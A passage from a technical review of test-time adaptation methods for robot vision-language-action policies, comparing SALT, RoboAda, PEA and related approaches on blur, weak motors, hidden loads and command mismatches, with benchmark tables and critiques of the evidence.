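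SALT adjusts only 2,560 numbers in a model with 450 million parameters. They belong to eight cross-attention layers, which pass information about the images and instruction to the part of the network that generates actions. Each layer has a key matrix W that helps determine how much weight each piece of information gets. Any matrix can be split into U·diag(σ)·Vᵀ, where U and V contain directions and σ contains the strength of each direction. SALT leaves the directions alone and rescales the strengths:

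W(β) = U · diag(σ ⊙ e^β) · Vᵀ

At β = 0 this is the original matrix. SALT keeps every entry of β between −0.15 and +0.15, so no strength can fall by more than 14% or rise by more than 16%. Each update takes five optimizer steps, and the steps are large enough for β to reach its limit within one update.

SALT resets β to zero at the start of each episode, so neither good nor bad updates carry over to the next.

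### Deciding when to start

The robot doesn't know when a disturbance begins, so a gate decides when SALT starts to update. It looks for an unusually large change in the image features from one replan to the next. Before deployment, Lee and colleagues recorded 20 undisturbed runs from five tasks to measure how much each of the N image tokens normally changes. The gate then gives each replan the score

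S = (1/N) · Σ clip((d_i − m_i)/s_i, 0, 10)

where d_i is the change in token i (one minus the cosine similarity between its old and new features), m_i its usual change and s_i the usual spread. If a token usually changes by 0.02 with a spread of 0.01, a change of 0.05 contributes 3 to the sum. The threshold is 0.9 times the highest score from any undisturbed calibration run. Once the score passes it, SALT updates at every replan until the attempt ends.

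### The test and the baselines

Lee and colleagues tested each method on the ten long tasks of LIBERO-10, with 20 starting scenes per task, under five disturbances from LIBERO-Plus: motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, glass blur and fog. This gives 1,000 disturbed attempts per method. They disturbed both cameras, whereas LIBERO-Plus disturbs only the fixed one.

To choose when the disturbance would start, they ran the frozen policy in the same scene without a disturbance and picked a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through that run. They then tested every method in that scene, starting the disturbance at the same point and keeping it until the end of the attempt.

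One of the three baselines besides the frozen policy was ActMAD, a computer vision method. In *ActMAD*, Mirza, Jané Soneira and colleagues (2022) adapted image classifiers, as well as object detectors for cars that drive into fog or snow. The method stores the mean and variance of the network's internal activations on clean images, then adjusts the weights until the activations on new images have similar statistics. Lee and colleagues applied it to the vision encoder at every replan, using the eight most recent frames. This is a difficult setting for the method because eight frames of one scene may have unusual statistics even when the camera works properly.

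BID also uses the leftover, but requires no training. *Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Ibn Hamid and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to let robots replan often without switching back and forth between strategies. At each replan, the policy generates several chunks, 16 in this test. BID picks one that stays close to the leftover and resembles the policy's other samples more than those of a weaker policy, here an early checkpoint of the same model.

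Self-training is a control that uses the same gate and update procedure as SALT, but its target is the chunk the policy has just predicted from the disturbed image.

The table gives success rates in per cent. The last two columns show the average time per replan under disturbance, as a multiple of the frozen policy's.

| Method | SmolVLA, clean | SmolVLA, disturbed | GR00T N1.7, clean | GR00T N1.7, disturbed | Time, SmolVLA | Time, GR00T |
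|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 71.5 | 43.9 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ActMAD | 74.5 | 44.5 | 82.0 | 60.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| BID | 69.5 | 46.0 | 82.0 | 63.1 | 33.7 | 24.3 |
| Self-training | 71.0 | 42.9 | 82.0 | 56.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| SALT | 70.5 | 53.2 | 82.0 | 66.0 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

SALT regains 34% of the lost success on SmolVLA and 32% on GR00T N1.7, and it barely affects performance on clean images. On SmolVLA, most of the gain comes from Gaussian blur, where success rises from 25.0% to 43.0%, and zoom blur, where it rises from 29.0% to 42.0%. Glass blur harms the frozen SmolVLA much less, and SALT adds only two percentage points there.

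SALT's lead over the best baseline is convincing on SmolVLA (7.2 points) but less so on GR00T (2.9 points). If the attempts were independent, the difference between two success rates would have a standard error of about two points, though the shared scenes should reduce it. Glass blur accounts for about two thirds of the GR00T lead, and BID does slightly better than SALT under motion blur and fog. But BID takes 24 times as long as the frozen policy to replan, so SALT achieves a similar result in much less time.

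SALT also helped on LIBERO's three shorter suites, where there was less lost performance to recover. Average success rose from 74.3% to 79.4% on SmolVLA and from 87.6% to 89.8% on GR00T. In one case, on the spatial suite with Gaussian blur, SALT lowered GR00T's success from 87.0% to 81.0%.

### Why the old plan is a good target

At 1,000 moments when a disturbance began, Lee and colleagues measured how far two plans were from the one the frozen policy would have made from a clean image. The median distance was 0.643 for the leftover part of the previous plan and 1.294 for a new plan made from the disturbed image. Being one replan out of date reduces accuracy less than the blur does.

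The target's timing has to be exact. When the researchers shifted the leftover by four actions, a fifth of a second in LIBERO, success fell back to the frozen policy's level. Nor did it help to use a plan from another undisturbed run of the same task, which matched the stage of the task but not the arrangement of objects. Shuffling the actions in the previous chunk was slightly worse than no adaptation.

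The best target was the policy's own prediction from a clean version of the current image, which no deployed robot could have. It raised success to 56.9%, only 3.7 points above SALT. Even with this target, SmolVLA stayed almost 15 points below its clean success rate, so a large part of the remaining loss isn't due to the leftover being out of date. Five steps on 2,560 parameters may be too small a correction, or the blurred image may no longer contain the details the robot needs.

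### Why the changes must accumulate

| Variant on SmolVLA | Success under disturbance |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 43.9% |
| One update, when the gate fires | 45.5% |
| An update at every replan, each starting from the original weights | 45.0% |
| All updates except the one at the onset | 48.9% |
| Full SALT | 53.2% |

A single update helps little, even though it contains the best information the robot will get. Under Gaussian blur, one update reduced the median distance to the clean plan from 1.786 to 1.171, so most of the error remained. The robot also needs the correction again as it moves to new positions.

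Frequent updates achieve just as little if SALT discards each one. When SALT keeps the updated weights, the policy starts each replan partly corrected. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving the same later image to policies that had stopped updating one, two or three replans earlier. All of their plans were closer to the clean plan than the frozen policy's was, and the policies updated most recently came closest.

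The variant without the onset update is harder to explain. It skips the only target from a sharp image, except in the few episodes where the gate fired early, and still keeps more than half of SALT's gain. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making successive plans consistent, even if all of them come from blurred images. But SALT doesn't help when the images are blurred from the beginning, so consistency alone does not seem to be enough.

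### The effect of onset

| Onset, as a share of the clean run | Frozen | SALT | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first image | 32.5% | 32.9% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 33.5% | 50.0% | 16.5 |
| 25% | 40.0% | 54.1% | 14.1 |
| 50% | 45.1% | 57.0% | 11.9 |
| 75% | 53.9% | 62.5% | 8.6 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that SALT depends on a clean start. The frozen policy does about equally badly in both, but SALT gains 16.5 points if the robot first gets a short period of clean images and almost nothing if it doesn't. When the images were disturbed from the start, success rose from 3.5% to 8.0% under Gaussian blur but fell from 39.0% to 35.0% under fog.

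SALT resets after each episode. If dirt lands on the lens in the middle of a task, SALT can help the robot finish that task. But if nobody cleans the lens, the next attempt starts with a dirty image and an unadapted policy, and SALT doesn't work under those conditions.

Lee and colleagues suggest that SALT gains more after an early onset because it has time for more updates, about 44 per episode with an onset at 10% and 17 with one at 75%. But an early onset also causes a larger loss of success. SALT regains between 43% and 49% of the success lost relative to the clean rate of 71.5% at all four later onsets, so the extra updates may not make it more effective. In the main experiment, with onsets between 30% and 70%, it regains only 34%. This difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for the gains are six to seven points wide.

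Two further tests changed how the disturbance developed. In the first, the disturbance increased gradually over the first eight replans, so the early leftovers came from nearly clean images, and SALT raised success from 37.6% to 46.0%. In the second, the disturbance began suddenly and cleared after eight replans, and SALT raised success from 57.2% to 64.9%. Both tests ran SALT without the gate, updating at every replan, because a gradual change has no clear onset for the gate to detect and the gate can't switch off when the image clears. The gains are therefore evidence for using the leftover as a target, but not for the gated version that Lee and colleagues propose for deployment.

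### False alarms and missed disturbances

On SmolVLA, the gate fires in 26.5% of clean episodes. It was bound to be somewhat sensitive because its threshold is below the highest score from the clean calibration runs. Those runs also covered only five tasks, while the evaluation covered ten. In disturbed episodes, the gate fires too early 9.0% of the time and otherwise almost always fires at the first disturbed replan.

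On GR00T, the gate mostly makes the opposite error, missing real disturbances. It fires in only 12.5% of clean episodes, but it responds to the onset in 31.5% of motion-blur episodes and about 31% of fog episodes. In roughly six out of ten episodes with these disturbances, it never fires, so SALT runs as a frozen policy throughout.

Neither problem lowers the success rate much in these tests. False alarms matter little because SALT does little harm on clean images. The missed disturbances are mild, since the frozen GR00T still succeeds in 76.5% of attempts under motion blur and 78.0% under fog, compared with 81.5% on clean images. A disturbance that hardly changes the image features probably has little effect on the actions.

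SmolVLA does about as well without the gate. Updating at every replan gives 54.5% under disturbance and 69.5% on clean images, compared with 53.2% and 70.5% with the gate. The gate mainly saves time. Without it, an average replan takes 4.2 times as long as the frozen policy's, with or without a disturbance. The gate reduces this to 1.5 times on clean images and 2.9 times under disturbance.

### The robot waits

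These averages don't show how long each pause lasts. On an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor, the frozen SmolVLA takes 135 milliseconds to produce a chunk. A replan with an update takes 559 milliseconds, because SmolVLA must predict a chunk, train on the leftover and predict again. For GR00T N1.7, the times are 140 and 724 milliseconds.

The robot stands still while it waits for the regenerated chunk. Eight actions at 20 per second take 0.4 seconds, so a robot running SALT at this rate would spend more time waiting than moving. The simulated success rates don't reflect this, because the simulator pauses too. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) point out in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* that pauses between chunks also change how the robot moves, adding another difference from the training data.

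Their own solution is to compute the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. The algorithm fixes the actions that the robot will have executed by the time the computation finishes, and generates the rest of the new chunk to fit them. It worked on a physical robot with delays of more than 300 milliseconds. Shukor and colleagues describe a simpler version in SmolVLA's software, in which the robot requests a new chunk before it has used up the old one.

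SALT might be able to work this way with SmolVLA. At 20 actions per second, the robot executes about 11 actions during an update, and it has 42 in reserve. GR00T N1.7 predicts only 16 actions and executes eight, so its reserve of eight would run out before a 724-millisecond update finished. GR00T would need faster hardware or longer action chunks.

### The physical arm

Lee and colleagues also tested SmolVLA on a low-cost SO-101 arm with three tasks: placing two toy cats in cups, putting a block in a drawer and closing it, and stacking blocks. About 30% of the way through each attempt, they blurred the camera images, added digital fog, turned off the room lights or covered the overhead camera with a mesh. The arm executed 25 of the 50 actions in each chunk, leaving 25 over. It stopped for three seconds while someone turned off the lights or placed the mesh, so those two disturbances didn't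 begin while the arm was moving.

The main measure is a task-progress score between 0 and 1. In the drawer task, for example, the robot earns 0.3 for touching the block, 0.3 for putting it in the drawer and 0.4 for closing the drawer. SALT raised the average score across all tasks and disturbances from 0.49 to 0.61.

Partial credit has a statistical advantage. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares partial-credit and success-or-failure scores on the same recorded robot trials. The partial-credit scores separated all the policies, but 1,979 trials were not enough to separate two of them by success or failure. However, researchers choose how much credit to give for half a task, and a block left beside the drawer may be worth nothing to someone who wanted it put away.

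The number of completed tasks is much less impressive. In 240 disturbed trials per method, the frozen policy completed 21, self-training 18, ActMAD 23, BID 32 and SALT 47. SALT more than doubled the frozen policy's total but still failed in about four in five trials. Without a disturbance, the frozen policy completed 30 of 60 trials, so SALT regained about 26% of the success rate lost to the disturbances, not far below its share in simulation. SALT's lead over the frozen policy is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for its lead over BID is borderline.

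The drawer task accounted for 31 of the 47 successes, 14 of them with the lights off. But the frozen policy completed 9 of 20 drawer trials in the dark and 10 of 20 with the lights on, so darkness had hardly affected it. The five extra successes in the dark must therefore be mostly luck or a general improvement rather than recovery from the disturbance. SALT completed only one of its 80 disturbed stacking trials, but the frozen policy completed only 4 of 20 stacking trials even with clean images.

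A higher progress score also doesn't always mean more completed tasks. When digital fog covered the images in the cat task, SALT had the highest progress score but completed no trials, while BID completed one.

### Disturbances that SALT may not handle

The leftover is a good target only while the old plan is still right. If someone moves the cup, SALT will train the policy to reach for where the cup used to be. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which also applies when the instruction changes. *Bidirectional Decoding* describes the underlying trade-off, in which a robot that sticks to earlier plans acts more consistently but reacts more slowly to the unexpected.

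In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) froze the fixed camera in LIBERO after the gripper had closed, so that it kept sending the same picture. Success fell from 95.3% to 6.7% for π0.5 and from 98.0% to 9.3% for a GR00T model. SALT's gate would probably miss this fault, because two identical images have a change of zero, which the formula scores as perfectly normal. Updating at every replan might not help much either. When Suh and colleagues froze the wrist camera, the robot's commands stayed almost normal for about 20 steps and then drifted away as the picture became outdated, so SALT would have no sudden disagreement between the old plan and the new one to correct.

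If a camera stops sending images altogether, another option is to substitute predicted ones. In *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) first train the policy on examples with missing cameras. During the task, their method, MINT, predicts the missing view from earlier images or from the remaining camera and the robot's actions. MINT stops using the prediction when it no longer passes a set of reliability checks. The policy's weights stay fixed during the task.

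In one set of pick-and-place tests, both outside cameras failed 30% of the way through the task. Each model was scored on the scenes it could solve with all cameras working. GR00T N1.5 completed 16.5% of its scenes, and the version with MINT completed 62.2% of its scenes. Much of the improvement came from training done beforehand, which requires someone to anticipate the fault. When every camera failed 30% of the way through, the version with MINT completed only 5.3%.

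## Weak motors and hidden loads: RoboAda

A robot can also fail even when all its cameras work. A worn motor, a hidden load or a slow controller doesn't change the first image, so the policy makes the same first plan as it would without the problem.

Later images show that the arm has fallen short, but a frozen policy still replans with commands suited to a healthy motor. If the motor carries out only half of each command, the arm again covers half the commanded distance and may run out of time before it reaches the object. A constant downward pull is harder to overcome, because the arm sinks a little whenever the policy commands it to stay level.

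In *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested Cosmos Policy on LIBERO's spatial suite. Cosmos Policy is a world action model, which predicts future camera images along with its actions. Its success rate fell from 98% to 15% when the researchers tripled the stiffness of the arm's controller, and to 9% when a 30-newton force (about the weight of 3 kg) pulled the gripper down.

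When a motor is weak, the robot's plan may still be right, since the path to a cup doesn't depend on the motor's strength. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by correcting a frozen policy's commands using the true size of the disturbance, which a deployed robot would not know. When commands were scaled, offset or delayed, the correction raised the success rate from 29.2% to 82.9%, so most of the plans were usable. The original plan is less certain to work for a heavy object, which the robot may have to grip in a different place.

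### What RoboTwin-Phys measures

*RoboTwin-Phys* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) varies 13 attributes across 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The objects' mass ranges from an eighth to four times the usual value, friction can fall almost to zero, and joint damping can reach triple the usual level. To rule out impossible cases, it includes only those an automatic planner can complete.

Changing only the visuals and layout lowers π0.5's success rate from 82.7% to 76.8%, and adding the 13 attributes lowers it to 31.6%. The other four models lose at most 2 percentage points from the visual and layout changes and another 47 to 55 from the attributes.

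That second loss can't all be attributed to hidden physics, because the 13 attributes include object size, camera position, and the height and tilt of the table, all of which a camera can reveal. The table can be up to 8 cm lower than usual, and a policy that has learned to close its gripper at a certain height would fail there even with normal masses and motors. Zhang, Ye and colleagues don't report results for the hidden attributes alone. They took the first two success rates from public evaluations and measured only the third themselves.

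### A label from the robot's own movement

RoboAda leaves the policy's weights and plan unchanged and corrects the commands before they reach the arm. To do so, it must determine how the arm currently responds.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues trained a small inverse-dynamics model on the healthy robot before deployment. It takes the arm's measured position at four successive steps and outputs the command that would have produced that movement on a healthy robot. The training data came from 1,200 runs of Cosmos Policy. The team randomly rescaled and offset the commands in three quarters of the action chunks, so that the model would have to infer the command from the movement instead of predicting it from the usual plan.

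Suppose RoboAda sends a 10 mm command and a weak arm moves 5 mm. The inverse-dynamics model outputs 5 mm, because that command would have caused the same movement on a healthy robot. The robot gets a labelled example like this (10 mm sent, 5 mm achieved) at nearly every step, without a reward or a human judge.

### Three hypotheses

For each of the arm's six directions of movement and rotation, RoboAda fits three hypotheses about how the command x relates to the label ν:

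- The robot is unchanged: ν = x.
- It scales and offsets every command: ν = ax + b.
- Its response also depends on its state z: ν = ax + b₀ + b₁·ψ(z).

The features ψ(z) describe, for example, the gripper's position and recent commands. They can account for a load that appears only when the robot picks something up, or a joint that is weak in some positions.

RoboAda fits the second and third hypotheses by Bayesian linear regression. Both fits start from the assumption of a healthy robot and gradually give older labels less weight. The regression estimates the gain a and the uncertainty of that estimate.

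How much RoboAda trusts each hypothesis depends on how well it predicts new labels before it has been fitted to them. After each chunk, the score of hypothesis m becomes

L_m ← 0.6·L_m + 0.25·Σ log P_m(ν)

where P_m(ν) is the probability density that m assigned to a new label. A softmax turns the scores into weights. Imagine that in every chunk the second hypothesis beats the first by 8 in total log-probability. After one chunk, its score is 2 higher and its weight is e², or about 7 times, as large. After two, the lead is 0.6 × 2 + 2 = 3.2, for a ratio of about 25. The lead can't exceed 5, so the weights can still shift back within a few chunks if the robot recovers.

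Random noise has no pattern to predict, so a flexible hypothesis can fit it after the fact but gains no lasting advantage.

### The corrected command

With a single hypothesis and no offset, the choice of command is a short calculation. Let p be the planned movement, and let the gain have an estimated value a with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of a command x is

(ax − p)² + σ²x²

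The second term grows with the command, because an error in the gain does more damage when the command is large. The expression is smallest at

x = ap / (a² + σ²)

The correction shrinks as the uncertainty σ grows. For a planned movement of 10 mm and an estimated gain of 0.5, the best command is 20 mm if the estimate is perfectly certain, about 19 mm at σ = 0.1, and 10 mm at σ = 0.5, the same as the original plan. With this formula alone, the command would fall below 10 mm at higher values of σ and approach zero as σ kept growing.

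The unchanged-robot hypothesis pulls it towards the original plan instead. If that hypothesis and the weak-motor one (at σ = 0.1) have equal weight, the command is 11.9 mm. The general formula combines all the hypotheses with their weights π_m:

x = Σ π_m [a_m(p − b_m) − c_m] / Σ π_m (a_m² + v_m)

Here b_m is the predicted offset, v_m the variance of the gain, and c_m the covariance of gain and offset.

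RoboAda executes the first chunk as planned, because it has no labels yet. It also tests for delay and, if commands arrive late, skips the first actions of each new chunk, which would be out of date by the time they took effect. The whole procedure adds about a millisecond per step for Cosmos Policy, whereas a SALT update pauses the robot for over half a second.

### Five policies, eleven shifts

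Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested two world action models (Cosmos Policy and Fast-WAM) and three VLA models (π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT) on LIBERO. The eleven shifts were:

- commands scaled to 0.5 or 0.3 of their size, or dropping to 0.3 partway through
- a much softer controller
- a delay of six steps
- a constant offset, or one drawn at random for each attempt
- a downward force of 20 newtons, or one of 35 newtons only while the robot holds an object
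- either of two joints with reduced torque

Average success rose from 27.8% to 62.9%, with 4,400 attempts per policy. For the three VLA models alone, it rose from about 30% to 63%. All five policies used the same inverse-dynamics model and settings, although the team had developed them on Cosmos Policy.

The correction also saved time. With the 35-newton load, the frozen Cosmos Policy ran out of time after 280 steps in one attempt, while RoboAda finished the same task in 167. Part of the frozen policy's drop in performance therefore depends on LIBERO's time limits, and a slow arm might succeed more often with more time.

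RoboAda needs four to six chunks to estimate a reduced gain correctly. At 16 steps per chunk and 20 steps per second, that takes three to five seconds, a substantial part of a short task. Even so, it closed 91% of the gap between the frozen policy and the one corrected with the true values. The remaining shortfall of about five points comes from having to estimate the disturbance. A larger loss remains even when the true values are known, partly because a motor at 30% strength can't make the fastest planned movements under any permitted command.

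### Seven rivals and the no-harm test

Zhang, Jin and colleagues also compared RoboAda with seven other adaptation methods on seven of the eleven shifts. These methods represent the changed robot in different ways. The RMA-style method uses a previously trained network to infer the robot's condition from recent movements. GrBAL updates a model of the robot's response with one gradient step per chunk, and ALRA adjusts a gain and an offset by gradient descent. The others are AdaJEPA, JEPA-TTT, Sandwich-Residuals and a TTT layer.

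The table gives success rates in per cent, and the share of lost success that RoboAda regained.

| Policy | Frozen, shifted | Best rival, shifted | RoboAda, shifted | Frozen, no shift | RoboAda, no shift | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 33.0 | 52.3 (GrBAL) | 69.6 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 59% |
| π0.5 | 44.9 | 53.5 (RMA-style) | 70.7 | 96.3 | 93.8 | 50% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 34.6 | 44.7 (RMA-style) | 63.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 45% |
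| Fast-WAM | 27.9 | 36.3 (ALRA) | 48.4 | 86.3 | 82.5 | 35% |

RoboAda leads the other methods by 12 to 18 points. The other methods had some help, because they all used RoboAda's labels and its test for delay. But none of them was designed for policies that output action chunks, so the RoboAda team had to rebuild each one. The results are therefore better evidence about the rebuilt versions than about the original methods.

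An adaptation method should also not reduce performance when conditions haven't changed. Zhang, Jin and colleagues count a method as harmless if its success rate without a shift is at most 5 percentage points below the frozen policy's, and only RoboAda meets this standard on all four policies. Several other methods clearly lower success. GrBAL, the strongest of them on Cosmos Policy, lowers that policy's success rate without a shift from 95.0% to 81.3%, and Fast-WAM's from 86.3% to 61.3%.

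ALRA comes much closer to passing. It matches the frozen Cosmos Policy exactly but loses 6.3 points on Fast-WAM, where RoboAda loses 3.8. The Fast-WAM scores are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests 80 attempts, with ALRA losing five successes and RoboAda three. ALRA fails more clearly in another set of tests on π0.5, dropping from 99.2% to 91.7%. The threshold is also lenient for a good policy. A drop from 97% to 92% would pass, even though the robot would fail more than twice as often.

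The test doesn't cover the harm RoboAda can do under a mild shift. When objects in LIBERO's spatial suite became 100 times heavier, the frozen π0.5 still succeeded in 96 of 100 attempts, while π0.5 with RoboAda succeeded in 87.

### Where the correction helps little

RoboAda works best when the disturbance is systematic. Under the constant offsets from Guo and colleagues' RobustVLA tests, it raised success by 20 to 40 points, depending on the policy. Under their random, zero-mean noise, it gained only 3 to 8 points. Random errors are hard to predict from earlier ones, so RoboAda can correct little of the noise.

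Sudden pushes are also difficult. When a 200-newton force pushed the gripper for about five steps, the frozen π0 succeeded in 28.5% of attempts, and RoboAda raised this to 34.8%. RobustVLA, which retrains π0 before deployment, reached 40.8%. The push probably ends before RoboAda can learn from it. The robot then needs a good plan from an unfamiliar position, and RoboAda doesn't change the plan. Across all of Guo and colleagues' action disturbances, however, RoboAda succeeded more often than RobustVLA, at 65.8% against 53.3%.

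RoboAda's labels describe only the movement of the arm, so they don't show when a smooth bottle slips through the gripper while the arm moves normally. RoboAda also never changes the gripper command, so it can't squeeze harder. It therefore probably can't handle several of RoboTwin-Phys's attributes, such as low friction. Zhang, Jin and colleagues cite that benchmark as motivation but did not test RoboAda on it. Their test on the two-armed robot used eight tasks that Fast-WAM already did well and added small offsets to the joint commands. RoboAda raised success from 24.9% to 78.8%, almost the 81.3% without a disturbance, but an offset is the kind of error that it can represent.

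Making LIBERO's objects 100 times heavier brings their median weight to only 2.3 kg, because they start at a median of 23 grams, much less than real objects weigh. Making them 20 times heavier had no effect on the frozen policy in a pilot test. At 100 times, RoboAda raised average success across the five policies from 59.0% to 72.4%. Most of the improvement came from the object suite, where every task requires lifting.

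### Which part of RoboAda matters

One experiment ran the hypotheses separately on Cosmos Policy. The rows show success rates in per cent.

| Disturbance | Frozen | Gain and offset only | State-dependent only | All three, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven physical shifts | 26.7 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 75.6 |
| Zero-mean noise | 58.9 | 50.9 | 31.2 | 62.8 |
| Push | 44.0 | 48.7 | 23.5 | 61.0 |

Under the physical shifts, weighing three hypotheses works no better than using one. A gain and an offset are enough, and they reach 74.9% even with starting assumptions set by hand instead of learned. The weighting mainly helps when there is no lasting change to correct. With only one hypothesis, the method then corrects for noise as if the robot had changed, an error RoboAda mostly avoids.

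The team prepared RoboAda on synthetic robots with gains from 0.25 to 1.6 and offsets of up to 0.2, ranges that include the gains and offsets in the test. That preparation seems to have contributed little to the recovery itself, because the version with hand-set assumptions also did well. The preparation did help under noise, where the hand-set version reached only 38.3%.

It's a little surprising that ALRA did so much worse, since it also adjusts a gain and an offset from the same labels. Its gradient updates may be too slow for an attempt that lasts a few hundred steps, whereas RoboAda calculates the best fit directly after each chunk.

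### Adapting the policy instead of the commands

RoboAda has run only in simulation, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues say the next step is to run it on a physical robot. They also do not guarantee that the corrections remain stable when they feed back into the robot's movement.

In *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind SALT, used physical arms. Their self-compensating VLA also compares each command with the resulting movement, but it uses the difference to train the policy. If the policy commands 10 mm and the arm moves 8 mm, the training target becomes 12 mm. The method trains a small set of LoRA weights on these targets while the robot works.

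Nothing in this rule itself stops the commands from growing. At a gain of 0.5, a 10 mm command moves the arm 5 mm, so the rule sets a target of 15 mm. When the policy sends 15 mm, the arm moves 7.5 mm and the next target is 22.5 mm, although 20 mm would produce the planned 10 mm movement. This happens because the rule compares the movement with the latest command, whereas RoboAda keeps the original plan. A very low learning rate and a penalty for moving away from the starting weights presumably prevent the commands from growing out of control.

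In simulation, RoboAda brought modest gains on the team's RoboStress benchmark, which models friction, play in the gears, flexible joints and errors in compensating for gravity. Average success rose from 49.1% to 56.6% for π0.5 and from 41.7% to 44.2% for π0. The gains were much larger on five joint-level shifts adapted from RoboStress, where π0.5's success rose from 45.7% to 75.7%. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the adapted version leaves out the play in the gears and the flexible joints.

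On two physical Piper arms, the self-compensating policy gained much more than in simulation. With π0.5, success over 100 attempts rose from 43% to 76% on a new arm and from 43% to 74% on one that had been in use for a year. These are some of the largest gains on physical robots for any adaptation method, but they came from correcting a mismatch between commands and movement that was already there, not from recovering performance lost to wear. The new arm followed its commands almost as poorly as the old one, and the team had fine-tuned the policies on demonstrations from the same arms, so there was no earlier, better condition to return to.

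Two of their comparisons suggest risks for RoboAda. In the first, the policy stayed frozen, and the robot subtracted the average error of the last chunk from the commands in the next. This lowered π0's success rate in simulation from 41.7% to 23.6%, probably because the correction ignores direction. If a weak arm falls 2 mm short while moving right, the next chunk gets an extra 2 mm to the right, even if it is supposed to move left. RoboAda avoids this mistake by estimating a gain, so its correction changes sign with the command.

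The second comparison, on one task with a physical arm, is more convincing. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tried a disturbance observer, a standard control technique that estimates errors from joint feedback and corrects the commands. They describe their label minus the command as the same kind of estimate. The observer raised π0.5's success rate from 48% to 56%, only two more successes in 25 attempts, while adapting the policy raised it to 84%. RoboAda's estimate is more sophisticated, but nobody has shown that correcting a frozen policy's commands works as well on a physical arm as in simulation.

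### Probing the arm before the task

RoboAda learns from whatever movements the task requires, and it makes its first moves without any information about what has changed. Liu, Xie and colleagues' method, PEA (Probe, Estimate, Act), has the robot test itself before each attempt by making small movements in free space for 30 steps (1.5 seconds).

The robot moves along one axis at a time, two steps forward and two steps back. PEA compares the response with that of a healthy arm:

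movement = k · g · (command sent δ steps earlier) + β

Here k is the normal movement per unit of command, g the gain, δ the delay and β a steady drift. A weak motor makes the response smaller, and a delay makes it arrive later. The commands add up to zero, so if the arm doesn't return to its starting point, something must be pulling on it. PEA can calculate g, δ and β directly from the response. It divides later commands by the gain and adds an offset to counter the drift. If there is a delay, the arm pauses after each chunk until the last commands have taken effect.

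In six tests with a changed stiffness, load or delay, PEA raised Cosmos Policy's average success on the spatial suite from 61.0% to 89.7% without changing the policy. OpenVLA-OFT improved from 63.5% to 89.0%. Each regained about three quarters of its lost success. Individual results varied widely. Cosmos Policy recovered from 15% to 96% with the stiffer controller, but PEA lowered success from 79% to 62% with a softer one on the goal suite. The formula has no term for stiffness and treats a change in stiffness as a change in gain.

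Correcting with an incomplete formula can be worse than not correcting at all. When the team estimated only the gain, average success in the same tests fell to 38.0%, compared with 61.0% for the frozen policy alone. With a delay, the response to a forward push arrives while the robot is already commanding a backward one, so the estimated gain can be negative and reverse the robot's commands. The frozen policy succeeded in 98% and 92% of attempts with these delays, but it failed every attempt when the gain-only correction was added.

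PEA assumes that the arm's condition stays constant during an attempt. It can detect a weight already attached to the gripper, but not the weight of a heavy mug the robot lifts later, because the probe has ended by then. RoboAda can respond to the mug's weight and to a motor that weakens partway through the attempt. A short probe might give RoboAda a better start, though neither team tested the combination.

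The probe could also disturb the scene. In the main tests, the simulator restored the starting position after each probe, which is impossible with a physical robot. When the team instead had the arm move back on its own, it ended within 2 mm of the start without moving any objects.

Liu, Xie and colleagues tested PEA on a physical Piper arm that had to place one cube beside another while carrying an extra 200 grams on its gripper. The frozen π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts, and PEA in 8 of 10. They acknowledge that a difference this large could be due to chance (p = 0.17). This version of PEA also included a trained adapter for visual changes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the probe.

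### When the commands mean something else

A robot can also respond wrongly because of a software error. The policy may output movements in the order x, y, z when the controller expects y, x, z, or it may send a change in position that the controller treats as a destination. *ActionShift*, a single-author preprint by Attri, tests such mismatches on four simulated tasks with cubes. The mismatches involve the order, sign and scale of the commands, the type of target, the frame of reference, the delay and the direction of the gripper.

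The policies' success rates fell from as high as 100% to between 0% and 0.7% when the conventions changed without notice. RoboAda could not correct a swapped axis order because it treats each axis separately, and its hypotheses don't include a command for x moving the arm along y.

Recovery depended on how much information the method had in advance. On the cube-picking task, a program with a list of nine possible conventions reached 92.9% success using only the robot's responses during the task. Six well-chosen test movements raised this to 98.7%. When the program had only the kinds of changes that were possible, success was 45.8%, or 71.5% with an added measurement of the gripper's fingers. Networks that had to learn the conventions from experience almost never succeeded.

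Attri used small policies trained with PPO or by imitation, not VLA models, and gave them state information from the simulator instead of camera images. The exact success rates may therefore not apply to π0 or OpenVLA. Different types of policy can also differ greatly in how well they handle delay. With a lag of two to four steps, the PPO policy picked up the cube in only 2.7% of attempts, even when a program translated every command correctly. A new policy, trained with delays and given its own last four commands as input, reached 52.8%. Cosmos Policy had lost little performance with a delay of one or two steps, perhaps because it plans a whole chunk of actions at once instead of reacting to each late movement.

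## Trying again after a failed attempt: FAR and ReCoVLA

RoboAda and SALT try to restore a policy's success rate after conditions change. Roboticists also use "recovery" to describe a robot dropping a cup, picking it up and finishing the task. A robot can improve at one without improving at the other. If it succeeds in half of its attempts and gets three independent tries at each task, it will complete 87.5% of its tasks, even though its policy is no better. A policy may also work as well in the dark as in daylight and still be unable to pick up a cup that has tipped over.

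VLA models are often poor at recovering when a task goes wrong. *FLARE*, which presents a method for teaching them to retry and reset, attributes this to training on demonstrations in which nothing goes wrong. Guo and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the models' fragility under action noise.

### How FAR chooses a different retry

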